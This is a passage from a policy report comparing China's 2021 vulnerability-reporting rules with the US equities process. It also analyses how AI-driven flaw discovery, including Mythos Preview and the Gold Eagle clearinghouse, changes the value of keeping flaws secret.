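Alibaba's report to Apache was lawful, because the rules encourage finders to notify makers, and the ban on telling foreign parties does not apply to telling the maker. The rules are unclear about whether a company must also tell the MIIT about flaws in other companies' software that its products contain. If they do require this, and Alibaba's products contained Log4j, the company had until about 26 November to report the flaw. Alibaba had no obligation under the rules to tell the MIIT if the duty covers only flaws in a maker's own code.

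The ministry may not have relied on the rules. A source told Scott and colleagues that it had more likely used a clause in Alibaba's contract for the partnership, and reporting by the Wall Street Journal also suggested this, though other outlets described the suspension as enforcement of the rules. The contract explanation fits the sanction better, because the ministry suspended a partnership, while the rules provide for warnings and fines. Alibaba was also in trouble with the government for other reasons, and regulators had fined it $2.8 billion that April under competition law.

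Whatever its legal basis, the suspension gave large Chinese companies a reason to tell the MIIT early about serious flaws in other people's software. If Alibaba had done so within two days, the ministry and the bodies it shares reports with would have known about the flaw about 13 days before Chen warned that word was getting out. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j for the American government, worried that the suspension might also have "a chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure". A researcher who expects trouble for telling a foreign software maker first may decide not to tell it at all.

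### Where a report goes

The MIIT's reporting platform is also known as the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). The platform opened on 1 September 2021, the day the rules took effect, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. It does not publish flaws. Cary and Del Rosso found that only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number could use it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, so outsiders know little about its internal workings.

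From there each report goes to the police ministry's notification centre and to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks. CNCERT/CC shares flaws from its own database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), with partner organisations. The 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, runs a separate database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD).

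Only some of the steps between a maker and a state hacker are on the public record:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A maker reports a flaw to the MIIT within two days | Written in the rules, Article 7 |
| The MIIT platform passes the report to the police ministry's centre and CNCERT/CC | Written in the rules, Article 7 |
| CNCERT/CC shares flaws from the CNVD with partners, including an MSS office | Documented by Cary and Del Rosso |
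| That MSS office receives makers' reports while the flaws are still unfixed | Inferred |
| Security companies supply the MSS-run CNNVD with flaws every year | Documented by Cary and Del Rosso |
| The MSS gives flaws from either source to its hackers | Inferred |

The CNVD's partners are supposed to use what they receive to protect their customers. But Cary and Del Rosso found that they include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to carry out and defend against long-running intrusions. Another partner is TopSec, the company whose firewall flaws the NSA kept secret. Cary and Del Rosso describe TopSec as a known contractor for the Chinese military, with links to the theft of data from Anthem, an American health insurer.

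Formally, a report has to pass through only the MIIT and CNCERT/CC to reach an MSS office. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the office has access to reports made under the 2021 rules. This is plausible, since the CNVD gives its users early warning of flaws. But Cary and Del Rosso say they cannot confirm whether security companies see every report on the MIIT's platform, and outsiders do not know how much the CNVD passes on before a patch is ready.

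The MSS gets flaws more directly from the companies that support the CNNVD, which grew in number from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. According to the database's handbook, a company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people to look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also give the MSS early warning of at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the requirements for all three tiers add up to at least 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These totals are quotas, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies meet them because the CNNVD's public entries do not credit the companies.

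The 2021 rules encourage reporting to the CNNVD but do not require it. Article 10 lists four databases that finders are welcome to use, one of which belongs to the China Information Security Evaluation Center, the 13th Bureau's public name. A flaw could also reach the MSS through a company that works with both ministries. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso identified as members of the MIIT's databases, 48 also contribute to the CNNVD. The two researchers think such companies have an incentive to act as go-betweens, but they do not show any company doing so.

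### Whether reports feed state hacking

The best evidence that the MSS has used reported flaws for hacking predates the rules. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future analysed when the CNNVD published flaws. Chinese reporting was generally faster than American reporting, so long delays merited a closer look. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary of the work, the delayed flaws were highly critical, and the MSS had probably passed them to its hackers. When someone else made such a flaw public, the MSS published it too.

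A delay alone would be weak evidence, since serious flaws can take longer to check, but two later findings make an innocent explanation harder to believe. In March 2018 Recorded Future reported that China had altered the public data to conceal the ministry's influence, and Cary and Del Rosso found that the database's older monthly reports had disappeared from its website. Still, the analysis concerns flaws that people reported voluntarily to an MSS database, so it cannot show what happens to reports that makers have to send to a different ministry. It would also be hard to repeat, because the CNNVD now publishes only flaws that are already public elsewhere.

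Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* described a rise in the number of zero-days that China-based hacking groups were using, and called it a "likely" result of the new reporting duty. The company sees a great many attacks, and the timing fits. But it had less than a year of data, which Cary and Del Rosso concede is too little to establish a trend. Chinese groups might also have found or bought more flaws, or defenders might have become better at noticing zero-days. To tie the increase to the rules, Microsoft would have to show that makers had reported some of the same flaws to the MIIT before the attacks, but it cannot see the reports on the MIIT's platform.

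Cary and Del Rosso looked for signs that the state was withholding reports of flaws from the makers of the affected products. The CNVD has a section for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. It published a few hundred flaws a year between 2018 and 2020 but only ten in 2022. They argue that if the MIIT had been telling makers about the flaws it received, the makers would have released patches and the CNVD would then have published the flaws. A foreign company that reports its own flaws to the MIIT also told them that it got no reports back about flaws others had found in its products. The company said it was receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

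This suggests that the ministry receives reports of some flaws and does not pass them on. But researchers may instead have become reluctant to report flaws, or makers of industrial equipment may be slow to patch them, which under the 2021 rules also delays publication. Even if the ministry is failing to pass on reports, it may be disorganised. That failure would leave the flaws open for state hackers to use, but would not show that they use them.

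*Dragon Tails* tested a different worry, that the rules would stop Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign makers. Makers often credit the person or organisation that reported a flaw, so Scott and colleagues collected these credits from Apple (14,740 records), Microsoft (4,355), Red Hat (3,307), VMware (1,363) and F5 (335) and identified each organisation's country where they could. They looked for a fall in credits to Chinese organisations at three points: July 2020, when the reporting duty first appeared in a draft; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

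Only Microsoft's records showed a significant fall at any of these dates. Credits to Chinese organisations dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed around that level. A statistical model based on earlier Chinese credits and the number of credits from everywhere else predicted about 27 a month if nothing had changed. The actual average was 61% lower, with a 95% interval of 37% to 86%.

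Chinese law was probably not the main cause of the fall in Chinese credits. Qihoo 360 accounted for 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 of the 230 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Department of Commerce had put the company on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign firms. Scott and colleagues think the listing explains the fall better than the draft rules do. Credits to individuals, to organisations of unknown nationality or to nobody rose by a similar amount at the same time, so some of the missing flaws may have reached Microsoft without Qihoo's name on them.

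The study cannot settle whether the reports are used for hacking. If a Chinese company tells Microsoft and the MIIT about a flaw on the same day, Microsoft's records look the same as they would have before the rules. The study also ended in 2022, when many newly public flaws could still have been reported before the rules took effect. Its results are evidence against an immediate collapse in Chinese reporting, at least to these five companies.

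None of this work traces a single flaw from a maker's report to an attack. The MSS probably used flaws from its own database for hacking before 2018, and it would be surprising if it had stopped while increasing the number of companies that supply it. The case that makers' compulsory reports reach its hackers is weaker. It rests on the MSS office's place among the CNVD's partners, Microsoft's observation, and Cary and Del Rosso's argument that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent to ignore such material.

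### The defensive case

Under Article 1, the purpose of the rules is to regulate how people find, report, patch and publish flaws, and to prevent risks to network security. The MIIT had similarly described the aim of an earlier draft, which was to "strengthen management of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019).

China clearly uses some of the reports for defence. According to CNVD's weekly bulletin, *信息安全漏洞周报* (2022), the database gathered 595 flaws in the week of 10 to 16 January 2022 and classed 368 of them as zero-days. That week it also sent 37 warnings to banks, insurers, energy companies and other important organisations and 35 to telecommunications operators, and coordinated work on 1,218 cases that affected local bodies. The MIIT's database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies repair their products. Cary and Del Rosso also accept that pooling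 reports could give Chinese defenders a real advantage. Security companies that see a report before a patch exists can write rules to detect attacks on the flaw, which American companies often cannot do until the flaw is public or they catch someone using it.

Cary and Del Rosso, however, argue that early reports have little defensive value because makers patch quickly. They cite the security company Mandiant's figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018–2019, and ask why a government would want to learn of flaws so soon before they are patched unless it meant to use them. Their argument depends on patches arriving that fast, but Anthropic knows of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it has reported. Slower patching makes early warning more useful to Chinese defenders, but it also leaves more time for an attack.

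A central store of unfixed flaws is also dangerous because foreign spies will try to steal it. Cary and Del Rosso give this as a reason for the United States not to copy the MIIT's platform. Beijing faces a similar risk, and it saw the damage a stolen exploit did in WannaCry.

That episode also makes it difficult for Washington to present secret flaws as a Chinese problem. Beijing accuses the United States of large-scale hacking, and in July 2021, within days of publishing the rules, it accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for more than a decade. The related charge that Washington hoards flaws does not depend on Chinese evidence, because Microsoft's president made much the same complaint and American officials admit to keeping some flaws.

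### The two systems compared

When a flaw enters the American process, the maker generally does not know about it, and the board can choose not to tell the maker for years. A maker that reports a flaw to the Chinese MIIT, however, already knows about it and can start on a repair. The Chinese state therefore has early knowledge of the flaw until the maker releases a patch and users install it. If a maker took the customary 90 days, the state would have about 88 days before the patch came out.

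The closer Chinese counterpart to American retention would be an MSS hacker or one of the CNNVD's companies finding a flaw and never reporting it to the maker. China has not published how it decides such cases. The United States has published its process, and Scott and colleagues note that Britain, Canada and Australia have made parts of theirs public. The rules for makers are therefore a poor guide to how many flaws the Chinese state keeps.

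| | United States: VEP | China: 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal agencies | Product makers must report; researchers face limits on publishing and sharing |
| What triggers a report | An agency learns of a flaw that is not public | A maker finds or learns of a flaw in its product |
| Who decides | The Equities Review Board decides whether to tell the maker | Reporting is automatic; the MIIT and the police ministry decide on publication before a fix; who decides on use by the state is not public |
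| Published criteria | Yes, but without weights, and one annex is classified | None for keeping or using flaws |
| Route to intelligence services | Direct: the NSA receives submissions, and the NSA and CIA take part in decisions | Through CNCERT/CC to the CNVD's partners, including an MSS office; separately, through the MSS-run CNNVD |
| Public statistics | 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023; no figure for flaws kept | Weekly CNVD counts of flaws collected; no figure for flaws kept or used |

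## What a secret flaw is worth once AI can find it too

American officials who want to keep a flaw secret have to judge how likely someone else is to find it, and Chinese officials have the same reason to do so. If AI systems make rediscovery much more likely, a flaw that was worth keeping secret in 2017 may not be now.

### An illustrative model

Suppose a state keeps a flaw secret and gains intelligence worth *v* a year from it. A rival finds the same flaw at a yearly rate *q* and attacks with it. The attack causes the state a loss *L* and exposes the flaw, which then stops being useful. The flaw can also disappear harmlessly, at a yearly rate *d*, for example because the maker rewrites that part of the code. The state discounts the future at a rate *r*.

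In a short time *t*, the state gains *vt* and expects to lose *qLt*. It still has the flaw afterwards with a probability of about 1 − (*q* + *d*)*t*, and discounting takes off a further *rt*. If *V* is the value of keeping the flaw, then

*V* = *vt* − *qLt* + (1 − (*r* + *q* + *d*)*t*)*V*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*v* − *qL*) / (*r* + *q* + *d*)

In the model, disclosing the flaw is worth zero, so the state should keep it secret only if *v* is greater than *qL*. The values of *d* and *r* affect how much the state gains or loses by keeping it secret, but not whether it should.

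Let *v* = 1, *L* = 5, *d* = 0.1 and *r* = 0. The loss from a rival's attack then equals the value of five years of intelligence, and the state breaks even when *q* is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but most of the rediscovery rates in the table come from research. The lowest is from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the RAND study of one private collection of exploits. The rates of 0.127 and 0.219 are from *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study of flaws reported to software makers. An earlier version of that study gave a range that includes 0.17. The rate of 0.5 is a guess at what AI might bring.

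| Rediscovery rate *q* | Basis | Value of keeping the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | Ablon and Bogart | 4.6 |
| 0.127 | Herr and colleagues, all software | 1.6 |
| 0.17 | Within the range of their first version | 0.6 |
| 0.219 | Herr and colleagues, Android only | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | Hypothetical | −2.5 |

The model leaves out two ways a state can suffer the loss *L* without rediscovery. Someone can steal the exploit, as happened with EternalBlue, or the state can reveal the flaw by using it, as may have happened with the Buckeye group. The model also leaves out the possibility that a rival who finds the flaw may exploit it quietly for years instead of attacking once. Finally, it counts only the losses the state cares about, which may not include those of hospitals abroad.

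It also assumes that *q* stays the same. A state that expects *q* to rise could use a flaw now and disclose it when *q* reaches *v*/*L*. The VEP's yearly review would be too slow for this if a new AI model could change *q* within weeks.

### Rediscovery before AI

Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a group of exploit developers they called BUSBY, covering more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. If an owner removed the public flaws from the collection once a year, 5.76% of it would have become public since the last removal in a typical year. The figure was 0.87% with removal every 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

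The same records support a much higher rate. From 127 exploits with known starting dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. They used methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They assumed a constant risk of discovery, so the yearly risk is 1/6.9, or about 14.5%. At that rate, the value of keeping the flaw in the example falls from 4.6 to 1.1. The figures differ at least partly because 5.76% is a median, and the yearly shares varied widely. Quoting only the lower figure makes secrets look safer than these records suggest. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought even 6.9 years was far too long. In his experience, the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three.

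Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records are incomplete. For example, two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other, and OpenSSL credited only one of them.

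The first version of the study, in July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Critics then found that many of the Chrome duplicates were not rediscoveries. Herr and Schneier accepted this in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), explaining that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the duplicates and that others were repeat reports from the same person. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's secret flaws others would find, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what those flaws are like. The revised rate of 12.7% is therefore the better one to use.

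Even the revised rate is about twice the RAND figure, and much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found a flaw that one private group already held, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two of the many people searching a product found the same flaw. The flaws also differed. BUSBY's developers had picked flaws that they could turn into working exploits, and about 60% were in closed-source software, whose code outsiders cannot read. Bug hunters often use fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing often finds different flaws from those that people find by hand, so few others may find the flaws that a private group finds by hand.

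Both studies suggest that much rediscovery happens early. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports made within a year of the first came within a month. One reason may be that people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, so the records miss later rediscoveries. But a new technique or a well-publicised bug can also lead several people to examine the same code at once. If that explains part of the pattern, a flaw that goes a few months without being rediscovered may be less likely to be found later than a constant *q* implies.

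Neither study measured how often a rival intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that the RAND figure may overestimate this risk. That is plausible, since a researcher who reports a flaw to its maker ends the secret without attacking anyone, and such cases belong in *d* rather than *q*. But the figure could also be too low, because a rival that keeps a flaw for itself leaves no public record. The Shadow Brokers' leak included real government flaws, and Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious ones (20%). They warn against relying on a sample of five from a collection of unknown size.

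### What AI has changed so far

Ablon and Bogart pointed out that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery, because different people using the same techniques may find the same flaws. Two intelligence services that run similar AI models on the same code may therefore find the same ones. But a large program may contain so many flaws that two searches mostly find different ones.

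AI has increased the number of known but unfixed flaws. Help Net Security reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 candidate flaws, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90% of those.

By November the list had grown to nearly 38,000 candidates. Anthropic knew of no patch for about 4,460 of the flaws it had reported, whereas Healey estimated in 2016 that the US government's whole stockpile was in the dozens. Most of the flaws Anthropic reported would probably be of little use to an intelligence service. But a rival with a similar model could search the same public code and find some of them before they are patched.

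Large companies have also found many more flaws in their own products. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies from October 2025 to September 2026. After the Glasswing companies gained access to Mythos Preview, their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese companies. Each had been disclosing an average of 29 flaws a month, so the rise amounts to about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws present in many releases of a product rose by nearly 80%. These flaws had probably gone unnoticed for a long time, and are the kind a state would hope to keep secret for years.

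The Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison because most are smaller and all publish under different rules, though Mosk found no sign that their disclosure had changed. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by only about 40%. That comparison had to end in May 2026 because Anthropic widened access in June and some of the 26 may have gained it. The effect was also smaller at first in the comparison with Chinese companies, about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between 40% and 120%.

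The average Glasswing company went from disclosing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to 32, which suggests that Mythos Preview contributed a good deal to the rise. Some of the rise may come from other AI tools or from changes in what companies choose to publish.

Mosk found no drop in the number of zero-days available to attackers, though there should have been one if the companies had been fixing flaws that attackers already held. Relative to Chinese companies, the share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large companies outside China, so the share seems to have fallen because the companies were disclosing more flaws that attackers were not using.

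This could mean that AI and attackers have so far found mostly different flaws. But the evidence is weak. The Glasswing companies have only about four known zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used after April. And a careful intelligence service can exploit a flaw for years before anyone notices.

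So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. They had exploited one of the 126 published flaws from Glasswing. But the first half of the year may be a poor guide to the second. Glasswing began only in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own bug-hunting tools in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Microsoft then fixed a record 622 flaws in July, up from 206 in June.

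Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include those zero-days, exploited N-days rose from about 3 a month to nearly 7. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and write exploits from them. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A group exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

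For the exploited flaws VulnCheck tracks, the median time between publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, even though companies were publishing many more flaws.

None of these figures measures *q*, because they mostly show what attackers do with flaws that makers already know about. A more direct test would be to give other AI models the code that Mythos Preview searched and count how many of the same flaws they find. The testers would need the code as it was before the fixes, and models whose training ended before the flaws became public. They would also have to let the models search whole programs, because pointing a model at the faulty function would make the task much easier than the one an intelligence service faces.

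The gap between models offers indirect evidence of how long a flaw found by AI might stay secret. Mosk notes that on one benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 for 120. This measures skill at using known flaws rather than finding new ones, but it suggests that a public model is not far behind Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If Chinese models are similarly far behind Mythos Preview, an American agency should not expect a flaw that only Mythos Preview can now find to stay out of their reach for years.

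So there is good evidence that AI has increased *d*, at least in the products of the Glasswing companies, but only indirect evidence that it has increased *q*. An increase in *d* makes a secret flaw less valuable but does not by itself make it dangerous to keep. In the example with *q* at 0.057, raising *d* from 0.1 to 1 cuts the flaw's value from 4.6 to 0.7. The state would still keep the flaw but expect to have it for about a year instead of six.

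### Easy replacement and slow repair

A higher *q* makes a stockpile riskier, and AI may also give defenders less time to react when a rival finds a flaw. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, while Mythos Preview wrote two of its Linux exploits in a day or less each.

But AI also makes a lost flaw easier to replace. Even before AI, Ablon and Bogart thought a few spare flaws might be enough for an attacker. A state with a capable model may be able to find a spare when it needs one, and could then keep its access to a rival's computers without holding on to any particular flaw for long.

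When flaws are easy to replace, a state gives up little by disclosing one, because it can soon find another. But its rival can also find another, so the patch protects less than it used to. In the model, both *v* and *L* become smaller, and the break-even rate *v*/*L* could rise or fall, so easy replacement alone does not settle whether to disclose.

The value of a secret flaw depends heavily on how many serious flaws the product contains. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, or a tenth to a hundredth of that after thorough review, and only some bugs are exploitable. They could not tell whether flaws were so numerous that two groups rarely found the same one, or just very hard to find. Anthropic's growing list of flaws suggests that they are numerous in open-source software. If makers eventually fix most of the flaws AI can find, flaws will become scarcer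 and states will have more reason to keep the remaining ones secret.

Slow repair also weakens the case for disclosure. The model so far assumes that a flaw is harmless once the state discloses it, but a rival can still find it before the maker fixes it. Suppose the maker fixes disclosed flaws at a yearly rate *D*, and the state stops using a flaw when it discloses it. Disclosure is then worth −*qL*/(*q* + *D*) instead of zero. With the same numbers as before, the break-even value of *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.22 if repair takes four months on average, and to 0.29 if it takes a year.

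Large companies seem to be keeping up with the flaws they disclose. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing companies had become slower to fix flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-buying programme, though they had fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days before they gained access. The companies may also have a backlog that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, most of which they had not yet disclosed. The evidence of delay is clearer for open-source projects, where most of the flaws Anthropic reported have not been patched. Slow repair is therefore a better argument for keeping a flaw secret in a small open-source project than in Windows.

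When users are slow to install patches, an intelligence agency loses less by disclosing a flaw, because it can keep using the flaw as an N-day against some of its targets. Disclosure also protects those users less, because criminals and rival states can attack them too. Secret flaws are most useful against targets that install patches promptly, which probably include many of the military and government networks that intelligence agencies most want to enter.

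AI is therefore unlikely to stop states from keeping flaws secret, but it gives them good reason to keep each one for less time. If software makers and rivals are both more likely to find a flaw soon, an agency gains most by using it early. It then loses little by disclosing the flaw if it can find a replacement. An agency that holds a flaw for more than five years, as the NSA did with the one behind EternalBlue, takes a much greater risk if its rivals can search the same code with AI.

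### Different software, different answers

Two states can agree on every rediscovery rate and still make opposite choices about whether to keep a flaw. The flaw's value, *v*, depends on how many of the rival's important computers run the product, and the loss, *L*, depends on how many of the state's own do. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *v* is 1 for both states. If one state runs the product in its hospitals and banks, its loss might be 5, and keeping the flaw would be worth −2.5. If the other has replaced the product almost everywhere, its loss might be only 1, and keeping the flaw would be worth 0.8.

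The flaws in TopSec's firewall that the NSA kept secret, for example, put few Americans at risk but exposed the Chinese networks that the firewall was supposed to protect. Similarly, if Chinese ministries replaced Windows with a domestic system, China would have less to lose by keeping Windows flaws secret, while American offices would be as exposed as before.

Unequal access to AI adds to the difference. The Glasswing companies make many of the products American offices depend on, and they have been searching those products for flaws with Mythos Preview. A Chinese agency that holds a secret flaw in one of them is now more likely to lose it to a patch. An American agency that holds a flaw in a Chinese product faces less of this risk, because Chinese makers cannot use the model.

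Independent researchers may narrow the gap a little. Mosk found that those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies. They also reported more in Chinese products, but that estimate is based on few people. Some Chinese products, such as TP-Link's home routers, are also common outside China, so an American agency that kept a flaw in one of them secret would leave some Americans exposed.

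The two states' decisions about whether to disclose a flaw should be most alike for software that both depend on and neither can easily replace, such as the Linux kernel and OpenSSL. Suppose a rival's attack would do each state as much harm as five years of intelligence from the flaw would do it good, and that makers repaired flaws quickly. Both would then do better to disclose any flaw that the other had more than a one-in-five chance of finding each year.

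## Who learns of AI-found flaws in the United States

When an American company's AI model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the company decides whom to tell, and it normally tells the software's maker. Since June 2026, the government has also invited AI companies to send it such findings and to give it early access to their most capable models. An agency may therefore learn of an unfixed flaw from a company or find one itself using the company's model.

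### Company policies

Anthropic's 90-day policy starts with a private report to the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had a similar practice in 2025. It gave makers 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details. In July 2025, Google also began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, including flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI system for finding them. Early announcements let other companies that use the product prepare for a patch, but anyone with a capable model also learns where to look.

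OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also starts with a private report, usually through whatever channel the maker has set up. A security engineer reviews each finding from an automated system before the company sends it. OpenAI does not commit to a publication deadline. It usually waits for the maker's consent to publish, but it may proceed without consent in cases such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the maker fails to act.

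The policy also allows the government to learn of a flaw before the maker does. OpenAI may, without the maker's consent, share a flaw with bodies that collect and pass on such information, "in addition to, or instead of" the maker. The policy gives CISA and national computer emergency response teams as examples, and includes bodies outside the United States. It does not mention the NSA. Because it excludes no country, its wording would allow OpenAI to report a flaw to CNCERT/CC, China's national response centre, though this seems unlikely. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy.

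Most AI-found flaws probably don't reach an agency before the maker fixes them. Glasswing's participants found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Many participants make widely used software, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone outside.

### Gold Eagle

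President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, whose participation is voluntary. The secretary had to consult CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. The clearinghouse must find and validate flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent, and help distribute patches. It must also coordinate participants' searches for flaws so that they do not all scan the same code.

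The administration announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Pentagon and open-source software providers, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Companies can report AI-found flaws through a platform that the government built with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle then validates the reports and removes duplicates, which are likely when several companies run similar models on the same code. Engineers from industry and government rank the remaining flaws and work on fixes. A senior White House official described this stage to reporters, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

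Gold Eagle informs makers through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an existing platform where finders, makers and coordinators can discuss an unfixed flaw in private. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's instruction that people reporting flaws found by traditional means should keep using VINCE directly. So Gold Eagle mainly sorts reports before they enter VINCE.

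According to the same alert, Gold Eagle is meant to deliver validated information to system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as well as to makers. The official told The Record that when the project launched, its administrators were still building a way to do this without leaks. Hospitals and power companies could benefit from an early warning, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

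Companies that share information also want legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some lawsuits, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the act.

### Which flaws the equities process covers

Whether the VEP applies to an AI-found flaw depends on how the government learns of it:

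| How the flaw comes to light | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| A company finds a flaw and tells only the maker | No. The VEP binds only government agencies |
| A company tells an agency about a flaw | Unclear. The charter requires agencies to submit unpublished flaws they learn of, but the 2026 order does not say whether this includes reports to Gold Eagle |
| An agency finds a flaw with a company's model | Yes, unless one of the charter's exceptions applies |

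Read literally, the charter could require the Treasury or CISA to submit a flaw that a company reports to Gold Eagle. In practice, the board probably does not consider most such reports. The government disclosed 29 newly submitted flaws through the VEP in fiscal year 2023, whereas CISA publishes hundreds of advisories a year on industrial equipment alone. The board would also have little reason to vote on whether to tell the maker when Gold Eagle exists to do so, or when the company has already told the maker.

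The NSA might still want to use the flaw before the maker fixes it. The order gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse, but neither allows nor forbids it to use what companies report. The 2015 act lets federal agencies use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, identifying vulnerabilities and prosecuting certain crimes. The list includes preventing a specific threat of death or serious harm, but not collecting foreign intelligence in general. The act would not stop the NSA from using a flaw that it had also found for itself, and outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the NSA had found the flaw independently.

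The order, the charter and the act therefore do not fully settle whether the NSA may exploit a flaw that Gold Eagle also learns of. The uncertainty matters most for open-source projects, which are often slow to fix flaws.

China could also point to Gold Eagle when Americans criticise its 2021 rules. Chinese officials could draw the same kind of inference from the NSA's role in Gold Eagle that Cary and Del Rosso drew from the MSS office's place among the CNVD's partners. The comparison is imperfect, because American companies can choose not to report and the 2015 act limits how agencies use what they receive. But Chinese officials cannot check whether the NSA respects those limits.

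The VEP applies more clearly when an agency uses a company's model to find a flaw, because the charter covers flaws that agencies discover. It may also apply to some of Gold Eagle's work, since the order directs the clearinghouse to look for flaws itself and the White House official said it would use Mythos to do so.

Under the order's voluntary framework, developers may give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An agency could use that time to find flaws in products before their makers have access to the same model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, objected in June that the order gave the government advance notice but did not say how the findings would reach defenders. Gold Eagle has since provided a route through VINCE for flaws that companies submit, but the order does not require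 agencies to submit flaws they find during the 30 days.

The terms of early access could also create a loophole. The order says that access must be subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the VEP charter has an exception for flaws that an agency can't disclose because of an agreement with a partner. If the agreement protected only the model, the agency could still disclose a flaw in Windows that it found with the model. But if the agreement also covered everything the agency produced with the model, the agency might claim the exception.

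### The NSA and Mythos

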